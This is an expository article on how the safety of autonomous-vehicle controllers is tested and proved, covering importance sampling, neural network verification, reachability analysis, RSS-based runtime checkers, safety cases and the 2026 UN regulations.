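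Developers can also replay recorded sensor data through new software instead of driving the distance again. This works less well when the hardware changes, because even moving a sensor can alter what it detects.

Betschinske and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they reviewed can fully replace road testing, although they call their ratings subjective. RAND, an American research institute, had warned in 2016 that even new test methods might not establish safety with certainty.

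### Testing dangerous situations more often

Importance sampling is another way to reduce the amount of test driving needed in simulation. The tester runs dangerous situations more often than they occur on the road, then weights each result to correct for this. The weight is the situation's real frequency divided by its frequency in the tests.

Suppose a particular kind of cut-in occurs in 1 of every 10,000 real encounters, but the tester makes it half of 1,000 simulated ones. The controller fails in 30 tests, all of them cut-ins. The raw failure rate is 3%, but each failure has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. The estimated real failure rate is therefore

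30 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.000006,

or 6 failures per million encounters. Ordinary random testing would need about 167,000 encounters to produce one such failure on average.

The estimate depends on the assumed frequency of the cut-in. If the cut-in really occurs once in 2,000 encounters, its weight is five times as large, which raises the estimate to 30 per million. Chance variation in the number of failures matters less here, since it would usually leave the estimate between about 4 and 8 per million. More simulation would reduce that variation but would not correct an error in the assumed frequency, which has to come from recordings of real traffic.

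The 500 tests without a cut-in produced no failures, but by the 3/n rule the failure rate in ordinary encounters could still be as high as 0.6%, or 6,000 per million. The estimate of 6 per million is a fair total only if the tester has other reasons to believe that nearly all failures happen in cut-ins.

The estimate also becomes unreliable when the tests under-represent a situation in which the controller fails. Suppose a pedestrian in dark clothes appears in 1 of every 1,000 real encounters but in only 1 of every 100,000 tests. In 99 out of 100 sets of 1,000 tests, no such pedestrian appears, so the estimate omits any failures in that situation. In the remaining set, a single failure has a weight of 100 and adds 10 percentage points to the estimated failure rate, although the situation can add at most 0.1 points to the real rate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026),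 which applies importance sampling to language models, calls this under-coverage and notes that it can make an estimate collapse even when the tests produce many failures.

### Accelerated testing in practice

Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) gave an influential demonstration of the method in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*. They simulated motorway traffic with CARLA and a separate traffic simulator, using recorded driving in Michigan to set how often the other vehicles made each manoeuvre.

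Importance sampling becomes inefficient when it has to alter many variables, as it would in a long drive among dozens of vehicles. The researchers therefore altered the behaviour of at most one vehicle at a time, and only at critical moments. They scored each possible manoeuvre by multiplying its real frequency by the estimated chance that it would lead to a crash, and picked the vehicle with the highest score. This changed less than 2% of the manoeuvres near the ego vehicle, and the rest followed their recorded frequencies.

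Two vehicles were tested over 400-metre stretches, one driven by conventional traffic models and the other by a policy trained with reinforcement learning. The table gives the number of tests needed to estimate each crash rate to within about 30%.

| Vehicle | Ordinary traffic | Altered traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 43.9 million | 87,400 | about 500 times |
| Learned | 141 million | 23,200 | about 6,000 times |

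In the altered traffic, the learned vehicle crashed in 4.6% of tests. Its crash rate in ordinary traffic was about one per 2.5 million kilometres, or one in roughly 6 million tests, so the unweighted 4.6% far overstates its risk of crashing in ordinary traffic.

The weighted results matched those from ordinary simulated traffic for all five types of crash in the study. This is strong evidence that the weights worked, but weaker evidence about real roads, because the ordinary traffic was simulated from recordings made in daylight on dry motorways. The simulated vehicles also chose their manoeuvres independently of one another and finished every lane change within one second.

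The group later combined a real vehicle on test tracks with simulated traffic, and reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. The US National Science Foundation article *Researchers leverage AI to accelerate driverless vehicle testing* says this work dealt mainly with moving objects and road geometry, and mentions weather as a possible extension.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied two learning-based methods to a commercial autonomous trucking system. Both found failures where ordinary random testing found none, and further analysis identified patterns of sensor error that the failures had in common. Estimating the failure rate also requires correct weights and a sample that represents all the likely ways to fail. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) therefore uses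 separate measures for how many of its generated drives end in a collision, how typical those collisions are, and how much of the variety of possible collisions they include. A generator that produced the same common crash every time would do well on the first two measures but poorly on the third.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator whose error bounds hold for a finite number of samples, so a developer can report a bound instead of a single estimate. The bound still depends on the assumed real-world frequencies.

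Subset simulation reaches rare failures in stages. A tester might find that 10% of drives bring the ego vehicle within 5 metres of another car, 10% of those bring it within 2 metres, 10% of those bring it within half a metre, and 10% of those end in a crash. The crash rate is then 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. With 1,000 drives per stage, the tester needs 4,000 drives. Ordinary sampling with that many drives would produce a crash less than half the time. The method works best if the score, here the distance to the other car, changes gradually on the way to a failure. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of testing methods in industry, practitioners say that they already use similar techniques but that scenarios with many parameters remain a major difficulty.

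### Situations that nobody has recorded

All these estimates need a list of situations and their frequencies, and the list may be incomplete. The number of types that appear exactly once in a set of recordings gives an indication of how much is missing. If 1,000 recorded encounters include 40 types seen only once, the chance that the next encounter is of a new type is about

40 / 1,000 = 4%.

If one of the 1,000 encounters is removed at random, its type will be missing from the other 999 only if that type occurred once, which is true of 40 encounters. This proportion, 4%, is the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next encounter will be of a new type.

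If the 300 passed drives came only from the recorded types, the 1% limit on the failure rate does not cover the 4% of encounters that are of new types. The controller may handle most of these well, but in the worst case it fails in all of them, and its overall failure rate is then close to 5%.

The recordings must be independent samples of the traffic the vehicle will meet. A thousand encounters from one afternoon will repeat the same types and make the list look more complete than it is. The result also depends on how finely the types are divided, as with a coverage grid. Separating cyclists by speed, clothing and road position will produce many more types that occur only once.

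A tester can also calculate the chance that the recordings missed a type of encounter with a given frequency. A type that makes up 1 in 1,000 encounters has a 37% chance of being absent from 1,000 recordings and a 5% chance of being absent from 3,000. Betschinske and colleagues describe work by Hauer and others that uses such a calculation to judge when a collection of driving data is large enough. They add that more data may never complete the list of types if the collection method is inadequate. For example, a fleet that records only in summer will not find snow, however far it drives.

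### Guarantees through a surrogate model

A surrogate model is a simpler model that predicts the result of a drive from its parameters. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Driving Systems Based on Model Learning* uses one to make statements such as "with 99.9% confidence, the vehicle avoids a collision in at least 99% of drives" about a scenario in CARLA. The method has four steps:

1. Draw values at random for parameters such as speed, distance and fog, run the drives, and record the smallest distance between the ego vehicle and the other road user in each.
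2. Train a small network to predict that distance from the parameters.
3. Run new random drives and find the largest error in the network's predictions, λ.
4. Use a verification program to prove that the predicted distance minus λ stays above the safety limit for every allowed combination of parameters.

The proof covers the predictions, and the statistics connect them to the controller. For an error rate ε and a confidence of 1 − η, the number of new drives K must satisfy

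K ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/η) + 1).

With ε = 0.01 and η = 0.001, this gives 1,582 drives. We can then say with 99.9% confidence that the error in at least 99% of further drives will be no larger than the largest error seen in those 1,582.

Counting passes gives the same guarantee with fewer drives, since 688 passes are enough for a 1% limit at 99.9% confidence. If the proof in step 4 succeeds, all 1,582 new drives must have passed, because none fell below its predicted distance by more than λ. Counting those passes would lower the limit to 0.44%. The surrogate is more useful when the proof fails, because the developer can divide the parameter space into cells and find where the predicted distance is too small. Li, Qin and colleagues (2025) developed this further in *QUANTIVA*. They certified five scenarios as safe for the learned controller InterFuser and found three oddities in its behaviour that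 they say ordinary safety testing could hardly detect.

The statistical part of the guarantee also depends on which runs are kept. In the earlier study, the controller under test, LAV, sometimes stopped in the middle of the road for no apparent reason, which made λ very large. This happened once in 3,000 runs of one scenario and 26 times in 3,000 runs of another. The researchers discarded these runs and retrained the surrogates, which reduced λ from 13.4 to 0.7 in the first scenario and from 12.0 to 2.7 in the second. As a result, the guarantee applies only to drives without such a stop. The 26 discarded runs were 0.9% of the second scenario's runs, almost as much as the whole 1% error rate. The stops did not violate the distance rule, because they left a large gap to the other road user, but a car that stops without reason can be hit from behind.

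The guarantee also holds only for the scenario and the distribution of parameters from which the tester drew the drives. Suppose the controller always fails in dense fog and never fails otherwise. If 1% of the simulated drives have dense fog, the controller can correctly be certified as 99% safe. If 20% of encounters with the same scenario on winter mornings in some valley happen in dense fog, the controller will fail in 20% of those encounters.

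## Proving properties of the controller or of a checker around it

The statistical guarantee in the fog example depended on how often the simulated drives included dense fog. A proof about the controller's network covers every input in a declared set, however rare, so it does not depend on such frequencies. A developer can instead prove properties of a simpler program that checks the network's commands while the car drives.

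### Bound propagation with two neurons

A hypothetical steering network has one input, the fog strength s, which ranges from 0 (clear) to 1 (dense). Its two neurons are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative results with zero.

- first neuron = max(0, s)
- second neuron = max(0, 2s − 1)
- steering = first neuron − second neuron

The steering output is 0 − 0 = 0 in clear air and 1 − 1 = 0 in dense fog, but it is 0.5 halfway between them, at s = 0.5. A tester who tried only clear air and dense fog would wrongly conclude that fog has no effect.

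Suppose the output must never exceed 0.6. Bound propagation starts from the range of the input and calculates a range for each neuron in turn. As s goes from 0 to 1, the first neuron stays between 0 and 1. The sum inside the second neuron, 2s − 1, goes from −1 to 1, so that neuron also stays between 0 and 1. The steering output therefore lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. This range is correct but much too wide. Each limit combines the highest value of one neuron with the lowest value of the other, and no single value of s produces both.

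CROWN, the algorithm that Ghalan and colleagues used, gets tighter bounds by enclosing each neuron's output between two straight lines. In the example, the second neuron is never below 0 and never above s, so the steering output lies between s − s = 0 and s − 0 = s, which gives a range of 0 to 1. Splitting the input range in half tightens the bounds further. For s from 0 to 0.5, the second neuron is always 0 and the output equals s. For s from 0.5 to 1, the second neuron equals 2s − 1 and the output is 1 − s. In both halves the output lies between 0 and 0.5, which proves that it never exceeds 0.6.

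The calculated range always contains the true range but may be wider. If the calculated range is within the limit, this proves that the network stays within it. If the calculated range crosses the limit, the result is inconclusive, because the network may exceed the limit or the calculation may be too loose.

### From a lane width to a steering limit

Ghalan and colleagues trained two steering networks for each of their CARLA roads, one on clear images only and one on a mixture of clear, fog, night and low-sun images. They first used a conventional path-following program to train larger networks to steer, then trained the four smaller networks to imitate them. Whenever a network drifted off course during training, the team added the path-following program's correction to the training data.

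At each sampled position along the road, the declared set contains every blend of the clear image and the degraded one (fog, night or low sun):

image(s) = clear image + s × (degraded image − clear image), for s from 0 to 1.

The verifier therefore has one unknown number at each position instead of thousands of unknown pixels. The team first tried a standard formula for fog. It reproduced CARLA's fog images fairly well, but the network reacted far more strongly to it than to CARLA's own fog. They left out rain because CARLA draws it partly at random, so two images cannot define its range.

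They also needed a limit on steering error. A car with wheelbase L that travels at speed v with a small, constant steering error Δ turns away from its intended heading at a rate of vΔ/L. After T seconds it has moved sideways by

v²T²Δ / (2L).

The car can move sideways by 0.668 metres before it leaves the lane. With v = 8.94 m/s, L = 3.005 metres and T = 1.85 seconds, the largest permissible error is

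Δ = (2 × 3.005 × 0.668) / (8.94² × 1.85²) = 0.0147 radians,

or 0.84 degrees. The network gives steering as a fraction of a 70-degree maximum, so the tolerance is 0.84 / 70 = 0.0120.

The time T represents how long a steering error lasts before the car either corrects it or leaves the lane. There is no theory for its value, so the researchers chose it based on the size of the steering bias at which highway laps began to fail, and used the same value on the arterial road.

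At each position, the verifier calculates how far any blend could move the steering from the network's output on the clear image. The researchers average these deviations over the whole lap, because a brief error that soon reverses has little effect on the car's path. An earlier version that tested only the worst single image rejected networks that drove well. A case is "certified" if no choice of blend strengths, one for each position, can push the average beyond 0.0120 in either direction, which does not imply approval for road use.

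### Where proof and driving agreed

The team drove three laps for each network in each condition and compared the results with the calculations.

| Network | ReLU units | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear images only | 5,152 | Stayed in lane, certified | Left lane, refused | Left lane, refused |
| Highway, mixed images | 15,456 | Stayed in lane, certified | Stayed in lane, certified | Stayed in lane, certified |
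| Arterial, clear images only | 50,944 | Left lane, refused | Left lane, refused | Left lane, refused |
| Arterial, mixed images | 101,888 | Stayed in lane, refused | Stayed in lane, refused | Stayed in lane, certified |

The proof result matched the driving result in 10 of these 12 cases. The table omits the four clear-weather cases because the deviation of a clear image from itself is always zero, which makes the certificate vacuous. The vehicle stayed in its lane in all five certified cases in the table. Both mismatches involve the same network, which drove well in fog and at night but was not certified for either condition.

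The researchers had set T using highway laps, so the six agreements on the highway are weaker evidence. The arterial road is the more independent test, and the two methods agree in four of the six cases there.

A refusal may agree with the driving result without explaining it. On the arterial road, the clear-trained network left its lane on every lap in fog and in low sun. At full strength, its calculated average bias was 0.69 times the tolerance in fog and 0.37 times in low sun, so a check of the full-strength images alone would have passed the network in both conditions. The bias was largest at intermediate strengths, reaching 1.01 times the tolerance at 41% fog and 1.87 times at 60% low sun.

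Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failures lay between the test cases, but intermediate strengths cannot explain the laps they drove. Those laps were all at full strength, where the calculated bias was within the tolerance, yet the car left the lane. Perhaps a large error at one bend was averaged out over the lap, or the car drifted and received images from positions outside the declared set. The calculation does show that checking only the two end points can miss the worst case, as in the two-neuron example. Driving at 41% fog would show whether the predicted failure is real, and the researchers plan tests of this kind.

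The worst fog bias is also only just outside the tolerance. The tolerance depends on the square of T, so shortening T from 1.85 to 1.83 seconds would bring that bias back inside it. The researchers report that every highway verdict holds across a 1.7-fold range of T, but the arterial verdicts are more sensitive to T.

The two refusals of the mixed-trained network have a different cause. No single strength of fog or darkness pushed its average bias past the tolerance, which fits with its clean laps. The verifier, however, allows the strength to differ at every position. The researchers found patterns of changing strength that pushed the bias to 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night, so a loose calculation did not cause the refusals. CARLA applies fog evenly along the road, and no lap could have reproduced these patterns. Real fog can be patchy, but it is unlikely to thicken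 and thin every few metres in a way that always pushes the steering to the same side. Allowing only gradual changes in strength would be more realistic, and the network might well pass.

There is still some reason to take the refusal in fog seriously. The team trained 16 more mixed-image networks for the arterial road and drove 83 laps under a stricter standard. None of the networks passed, and every one that reached the fog test failed it.

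### What the steering proof covers

The certificate for the mixed-trained arterial network in low sun covers the 133 sampled camera positions on the lap. Whatever the strength of low sun at each position, the network's steering differs from its steering on the clear images by no more than 0.0120 on average. Several further steps would be needed to get from this bound to a claim that the car stays in its lane.

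The sampled positions are about 14 metres apart. The proof does not cover images taken between them or images taken after the car has drifted to one side, which matter most for recovery. The average can also hide a dangerous leftward error at one bend if a rightward error at another cancels it.

The proof also measures only the error that the weather adds to the network's ordinary error. On a clear day, the network already strayed up to 0.40 metres from the centre of the lane, yet the tolerance allows the weather to add the full 0.668 metres. In low sun the car strayed 2.19 feet (0.668 metres), which equals the tolerance to the precision reported, and the case was still certified. A stricter test would first subtract the clear-weather error from the tolerance.

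The blends also simplify how fog looks. Thin fog hides distant objects and leaves nearby ones almost clear, but a halfway blend of a clear and a foggy image half hides objects at every distance. All the images come from CARLA, so the proof doesn't account for differences between simulated and real cameras.

The researchers point out that one calculation for the arterial road covers more than any test campaign could drive, because ten strengths at each of 133 positions make 10¹³³ combinations. Nearly all of those combinations are weather patterns that no car will meet, so the practical benefit is more modest, though still useful. In a few minutes on one graphics processor, about the time it takes to drive a case, a developer gets a warning that covers untested strengths.

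### Following a set of states around the loop

The steering calculation treats each image separately, whereas closed-loop reachability tracks the car's state over time. It starts with a set of possible positions and speeds, calculates a set guaranteed to contain every state the car could reach one step later, and repeats this until the end of the manoeuvre. If none of the calculated sets includes a collision, a car that begins anywhere in the starting set cannot collide during the manoeuvre.

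*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) analyses an automatic braking system. The car slows at 2.53 m/s² without braking, and full braking adds 5.40 m/s². Suppose the car is 20 to 21 metres from an obstacle and travelling at 8 to 9 m/s, and bound propagation shows that the network will command between 60% and 80% of full braking. After one step of 0.05 seconds, the distance is between 19.55 and 20.60 metres and the speed is between 7.66 and 8.71 m/s. Both ranges have widened by about 5%. The analysis runs for 238 steps, so small excesses like this can build up until the calculated set includes a collision that no real drive could reach.

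The calculation also requires the set of images the camera could produce at 20 to 21 metres, and no formula gives that. Researchers therefore replace the camera with a small network, called a world model or a surrogate, that generates an image from the car's position and speed. It is similar to, but simpler than, the generative models that testers use to create new scenes, and the verifier can propagate sets of inputs through it as it does through any other network.

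Akinwande and colleagues trained such a model on CARLA images of 32 × 32 pixels. Besides distance and speed, its inputs include a few physical conditions, such as lighting, so a proof can cover a stated range of them. They divided all starting distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells, and tried to prove for each cell that the car stops in time. The table also includes their results with an older image generator, which uses random noise instead of physical conditions.

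| Stand-in for the camera | Cells proved safe | Cells with a collision | Undecided | Computing time (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older generator, greyscale | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| New world model, colour | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

An earlier method left 38% of the greyscale cells undecided, so this is a large advance. Roughly 35% of cells have a collision, but this is weak evidence about the controller's quality, because from about 32% of the starting states the car is too close and too fast to stop in time even with full braking.

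The networks are small. The colour world model has about 29,000 parameters, and the network that estimates distance from its images has 98,000. With this distance network, the team proved 120 cells safe in about ten hours of computing. A larger, more modern network with 1.73 million parameters estimated distance more than twice as accurately, but the team could prove only 10 cells safe in about the same time. Developers may therefore have to choose between a network that estimates distance accurately and one they can verify.

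Researchers disagree about how much variation the camera model should have. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes the random inputs because they make the set of possible images much larger than the set a real camera produces. Its model draws exactly one image for each state, which gives much tighter results. Akinwande and colleagues object that such a model leaves out the changes in light and weather that make camera systems hard to verify.

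The calculation is demanding even with one image per state. Geng and colleagues analysed two seconds of braking in CARLA, from starting distances of 6 to 8 metres and speeds of 6 to 6.4 m/s, with some uncertainty about brake strength. Their rule, an STL formula, required the car not to collide and to end up within 3.5 metres of the vehicle ahead. The method gives a range of robustness scores for a whole set of drives, rather than one score for one drive, and the set passes if the entire range is positive. The best of the eight methods they compared left 55.55% of the starting set undecided after 800 seconds on an ordinary processor. The camera model and the controller, rather than the car's motion, caused most of the excess width in the ranges.

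### Assumptions that move into the camera model

Both teams state that their guarantees hold only for the system with the artificial camera. Akinwande and colleagues report a structural similarity of 0.823 between their colour images and CARLA's, but the experiments on the reality gap showed that a similarity score cannot predict whether a verdict will carry over. Two gaps remain between the proof and real driving, one between the world model and CARLA and another between CARLA and a real camera.

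Geng and colleagues address the first gap by training the model to generate images that produce the same braking command as CARLA's images, even if they look different. This is sensible, since only the command affects the car, but it makes the model specific to one controller. A retrained controller may respond to details that the old one ignored and the model never learned to generate.

In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) avoid a learned camera model by treating an image as a collection of parts that move and rotate, and calculating limits for every pixel from the geometry. These are true outer limits, which a learned model may not provide. They demonstrated the method on simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. A street has many more parts, and their appearance changes with the light.

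Another option is to leave the images out of the calculation and put limits on the perception error instead. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) derives these limits from recorded drives. In the simplest version, an engineer records the largest error in each of 99 drives and takes the 95th smallest of these values. The error then has at least a 95% chance of staying within that value throughout a new drive from the same source. Reachability analysis assumes that the error could be anything up to the limit. The researchers tighten the limits by calculating them separately for different states, since a camera image may be blurred at high speed and sharp at low speed. The result is probabilistic and, like the failure-rate limits for passed drives, depends on new drives resembling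 the recorded ones.

### A formula for a safe following distance

All these methods become harder to apply as the network grows. A proof about a checker avoids this problem because the checker can be a short formula that treats the network as a black box.

The best-known example comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules that the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017. Its minimum following distance is the formula that Zapridou and colleagues used to test their cruise control:

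d = v·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v + a·ρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

As before, v and u are the speeds of the ego vehicle and the car in front, ρ is the response time, a is the ego vehicle's acceleration during that time, and b and B are the braking rates of the two cars. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

With both cars at 20 m/s, a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², ego braking of at least 4 m/s² and braking by the car in front of at most 8 m/s², the distance is

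10 + 0.25 + 441/8 − 400/16 = 40.4 metres.

If the ego vehicle can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s², the third term falls from 55.1 to 36.75 metres and the required distance is 22 metres.

If the gap is at least d and all the assumptions hold, the ego vehicle will not run into the car in front. Suppose a developer assumes braking of 6 m/s² and the car keeps a gap of 22 metres, but a wet road limits its braking to 4 m/s². In the worst case, it hits the stopped car in front at about 12 m/s (44 km/h). The mathematics would still be correct, but the assumed braking would be wrong. That figure has to come from measurements on real roads and tyres.

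A cautious developer can assume weaker brakes, but assuming a deceleration of 3 m/s² increases the required gap to nearly 59 metres. In dense traffic, other drivers will keep moving into that gap, each time making it too short through no fault of the ego vehicle.

### Checking every command while the car drives

A following distance becomes a runtime checker when the car has a fallback manoeuvre, such as firm braking. The checker runs the same few steps over and over:

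1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The checker works out where the car could be if it carried out the command until the next check.
3. The checker tests whether the fallback would still avoid a collision from there.
4. If so, the car carries out the command. Otherwise it starts the fallback.

The checker protects the car for as long as it drives, whereas a reachability calculation covers a fixed number of seconds. If the fallback works at the start, and the checker allows only commands after which the fallback will still work, then it works at every later check.

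Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, proved such an argument for an ego vehicle on a single straight lane with another car ahead or behind. They used KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. The other car may accelerate or brake at any time, within the limits of its engine and brakes. The ego vehicle's braking strength and the time between its checks can also vary within stated bounds.

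Their condition for letting the ego vehicle accelerate behind another car reduces to the RSS formula, with the longest time between checks in place of the response time. They add one car length because their model treats each car as a point. The agreement with RSS is reassuring because they derived the condition for a different purpose and a computer checked every step of the proof.

The proof does not cover all traffic in a lane because its model includes only one other car at a time. The fallback is to brake when that car is in front and to accelerate when it is behind. This leaves open what to do when one car ahead brakes and another close behind speeds up.

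More general checkers calculate the area that each vehicle could reach over the next few seconds and approve a command only if the ego vehicle's area does not overlap with any other. Fan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator*, explain that calculating these areas exactly takes too long for use on the road in complex traffic. Faster approximations must overestimate the areas to be safe, which makes the car overcautious or leaves it with no permissible path. Fan and colleagues train a network to predict the areas quickly. The network may be useful as a warning system, but it can underestimate an area, so its approval does not prove that a command is safe.

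### What the highway proof revealed about its simulator

Prebet and colleagues also tested learned controllers against their proved condition. They started from a published case study, which supplied a written specification, a simulator called highway-env and some trained controllers. They trained new networks in that simulator and tested those. Each network chose between braking, keeping its speed and accelerating.

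The first network drove flawlessly in the simulator. A verification program then searched for every situation in which the network's choice would violate the proved condition, and returned 14,917 regions after 3.6 hours. The researchers simulated drives from these regions and found 538 crashes in ordinary simulated traffic, all of which the car could have avoided by braking.

In a further test of 1,000 simulated drives, the car in front braked hard and the ego vehicle had only its weakest permitted brakes. The unprotected network crashed in 99.6% of them. There were no crashes with a monitor that replaced unsafe commands with the fallback, or with a "shield" that instead picked the network's most preferred safe command. All the starting positions satisfied the condition of the proof, so a crash with either form of protection would have pointed to a fault in the model, the simulator or the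 program.

The researchers traced the failures to differences between the specification and the simulator.

| | Written specification | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The "brake" command | Always slows a moving car | In the original set-up, lowers a target speed, so the car may even speed up |
| Strength of the brakes | Anywhere between a minimum and a maximum | Always the maximum |
| The car in front | May brake hard at any time | Very rarely brakes hard |
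| Speeds | Never negative or above the limit | Occasionally outside this range |
| Motion | Continuous | Calculated in steps |

The first difference meant that the proof did not apply to the controllers supplied with the case study. For example, a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would respond to "brake" by lowering the target to 15 m/s and accelerating. The researchers therefore trained their own networks, with a brake command that matched the specification.

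They then trained a second, much smaller network, with two layers of 16 neurons, in traffic where cars often braked hard. It had no crashes in 1,000 drives behind a hard-braking car. By the 3/n rule, that supports an upper limit of about 0.3% on its failure rate for starting positions drawn in the same way. Verification still found 11,059 regions with unsafe choices, and simulated drives from these regions produced 8,713 crashes behind a hard-braking car. The two results are compatible because the verifier searched for bad starting positions, while the 1,000 drives started from randomly sampled ones. Even when a proof fails, the attempt can find crashes that a long run of random tests misses.

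The simulator's step size caused 221 crashes that seemed to contradict the proof. In each, the car crashed even though it made an emergency stop from a position where braking had been proved to be enough. Suppose a program moves a car at the speed it had at the beginning of each step. A car braking from 20 m/s at 5 m/s² should stop in 40 metres, but with steps of 0.1 seconds the program makes it travel 41. With finer steps, the false crashes disappeared, while almost all the crashes that the network had caused remained.

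Prebet and colleagues treated the specification as correct and the simulator as wrong, which they could justify because the case study came with a written document. They acknowledge that the model sometimes needs correcting instead. A developer would have needed both the simulator and the proof to find the mismatch, because the network never crashed in simulation and the proof alone would not have revealed that the "brake" command could speed the car up.

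### What the checker has to know

The highway proof and the RSS formula both take the positions and speeds of the other cars as given. In a real car these come from perception, which is usually a learned network itself. If the car in front is travelling at 20 m/s but the sensors measure 22 m/s, the calculated gap in the first RSS example falls from 40.4 to 35.1 metres, and the checker will approve a gap 5.3 metres too short.

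A developer can allow for such errors by giving the checker the worst values in the range that the measurements permit, such as the shortest gap to the car in front and the lowest speed for that car. The guarantee is then only as reliable as the range. If the range comes from recorded drives, as in the work with conformal prediction, the guarantee holds with a stated probability and only in conditions similar to those recorded.

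A margin does not help if perception misses an object completely, as Apollo missed the pedestrian dummy before the collision on the GoMentum test track. A checker that received the same list of objects would have found nothing in the way and let the car continue. A second, independent sensor might have detected the dummy, but the developer would need evidence that the two sensors do not fail in the same situations.

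## How safety cases, regulators and road records use this evidence

A developer who relies on a proof about a checker also needs evidence about the sensors. A safety case connects such pieces of evidence. It divides a claim about the vehicle into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, along with the assumptions that evidence depends on. A careful developer also lists defeaters, which are findings that would undermine a claim if true.

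### One claim and its defeaters

Suppose a developer claims that its vehicle, anywhere in its ODD, never passes a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. With named vehicles, the formula is

for every school bus e: always not (e is stopped with its signals active, and the ego vehicle is passing e).

The following table sets out an invented safety case for this claim.

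| Evidence | What it supports | Assumption | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| A traffic lawyer approves the formula. | The formula matches the law. | The law is the same throughout the ODD. | The vehicle starts operating in a state with different exceptions. |
| The controller passes 2,000 simulated encounters with stopped buses. | The controller rarely breaks the rule. | The encounters resemble those on the road. | Real vehicles meet buses from side streets, and no simulated vehicle did. |
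| Matched runs on a track with a real bus give the same verdicts. | The simulator is accurate enough for this rule. | The camera sees the lights as well on the road as on the track. | Low sun hides the flashing lights. |
| A proof shows that a checker blocks any command to pass an active bus. | The vehicle obeys the rule even if the controller proposes to break it. | The checker receives correct information about the bus. | Perception reports the signals as off. |
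| Engineers review recordings from the fleet. | The other assumptions still hold. | The review finds the violations that occur. | A camera on a bus records a violation that the review missed. |

The 2,000 successful simulated drives show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.15%, if the drives are independent and representative. A fleet that meets 5,000 stopped buses a week could still pass seven or eight of them illegally. Simulation alone therefore cannot support a claim that the controller never passes a stopped bus illegally. The developer has to rely on the proof, including its assumption about perception, or make a more modest claim.

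The wording of the formula affects every row. If the formula required only that the vehicle eventually stop, a vehicle that paused for two seconds and then drove past the bus would satisfy it.

ISO 21448 and UL 4600 are two of the main standards for arguments like this. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a camera performs badly in low sun or a specification leaves out a situation. Developers must look for scenarios that trigger such hazards, improve the design or restrict its use, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The argument must consider both known hazardous scenarios and those nobody has found yet.

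UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL, requires a complete safety case for an autonomous product. An independent assessor examines the case, and the developer updates it as evidence arrives from the road. The standard lists topics the case must address but does not set a pass mark or prescribe one kind of test, so a developer could follow it without writing any temporal-logic formulas.

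### What regulators require

In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. The forum voted twice on identical rules, according to the Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. One vote added them to a 1958 agreement, under which a vehicle from one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The other added them to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China but has no such mutual recognition. A UN official expected the rules to take effect in January 2027, although WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives a date about a month after the vote.

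The UN rules on automated driving systems apply to systems that perform the whole driving task, including those that hand control back to a person in some situations. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but the rules do not prescribe fixed test procedures. A session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, describes the drafts as relying more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after launch than on pass/fail criteria.

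The rules accept simulation as evidence, but virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News. A manufacturer that submitted CARLA results would therefore have to show that CARLA predicts the real vehicle's behaviour well enough to support the manufacturer's claim. Matched track runs, like those at GoMentum, would be useful evidence.

This demand predates the 2026 rules. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the procedures for approving fully automated vehicles in the EU, and its current consolidated version dates from March 2026. It includes principles for assessing the credibility of a "virtual toolchain", meaning the simulator, its models and supporting software. A separate UN regulation on driver assistance, available on EUR-Lex, has an annex on the same subject.

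The United States has no federal approval stage for automated vehicles. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates possible defects once the vehicles are in use. The US representative announced in January 2026 that her country would publish the draft UN rules for public comment, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The United States later voted for the rules, but the vote did not by itself change federal law.

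| Rules | Role of simulation | Validation of the simulator | Formal specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN rules of 2026 | Evidence alongside track and road tests | Required | Optional |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Evidence for approval alongside physical tests | Required | Optional |
| US federal law | No set role before launch, but NHTSA can demand simulation results in an investigation | No general requirement | Optional |
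| Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Detailed rules on evidence still to come | Not yet settled | Optional, with draft principles in ordinary language |

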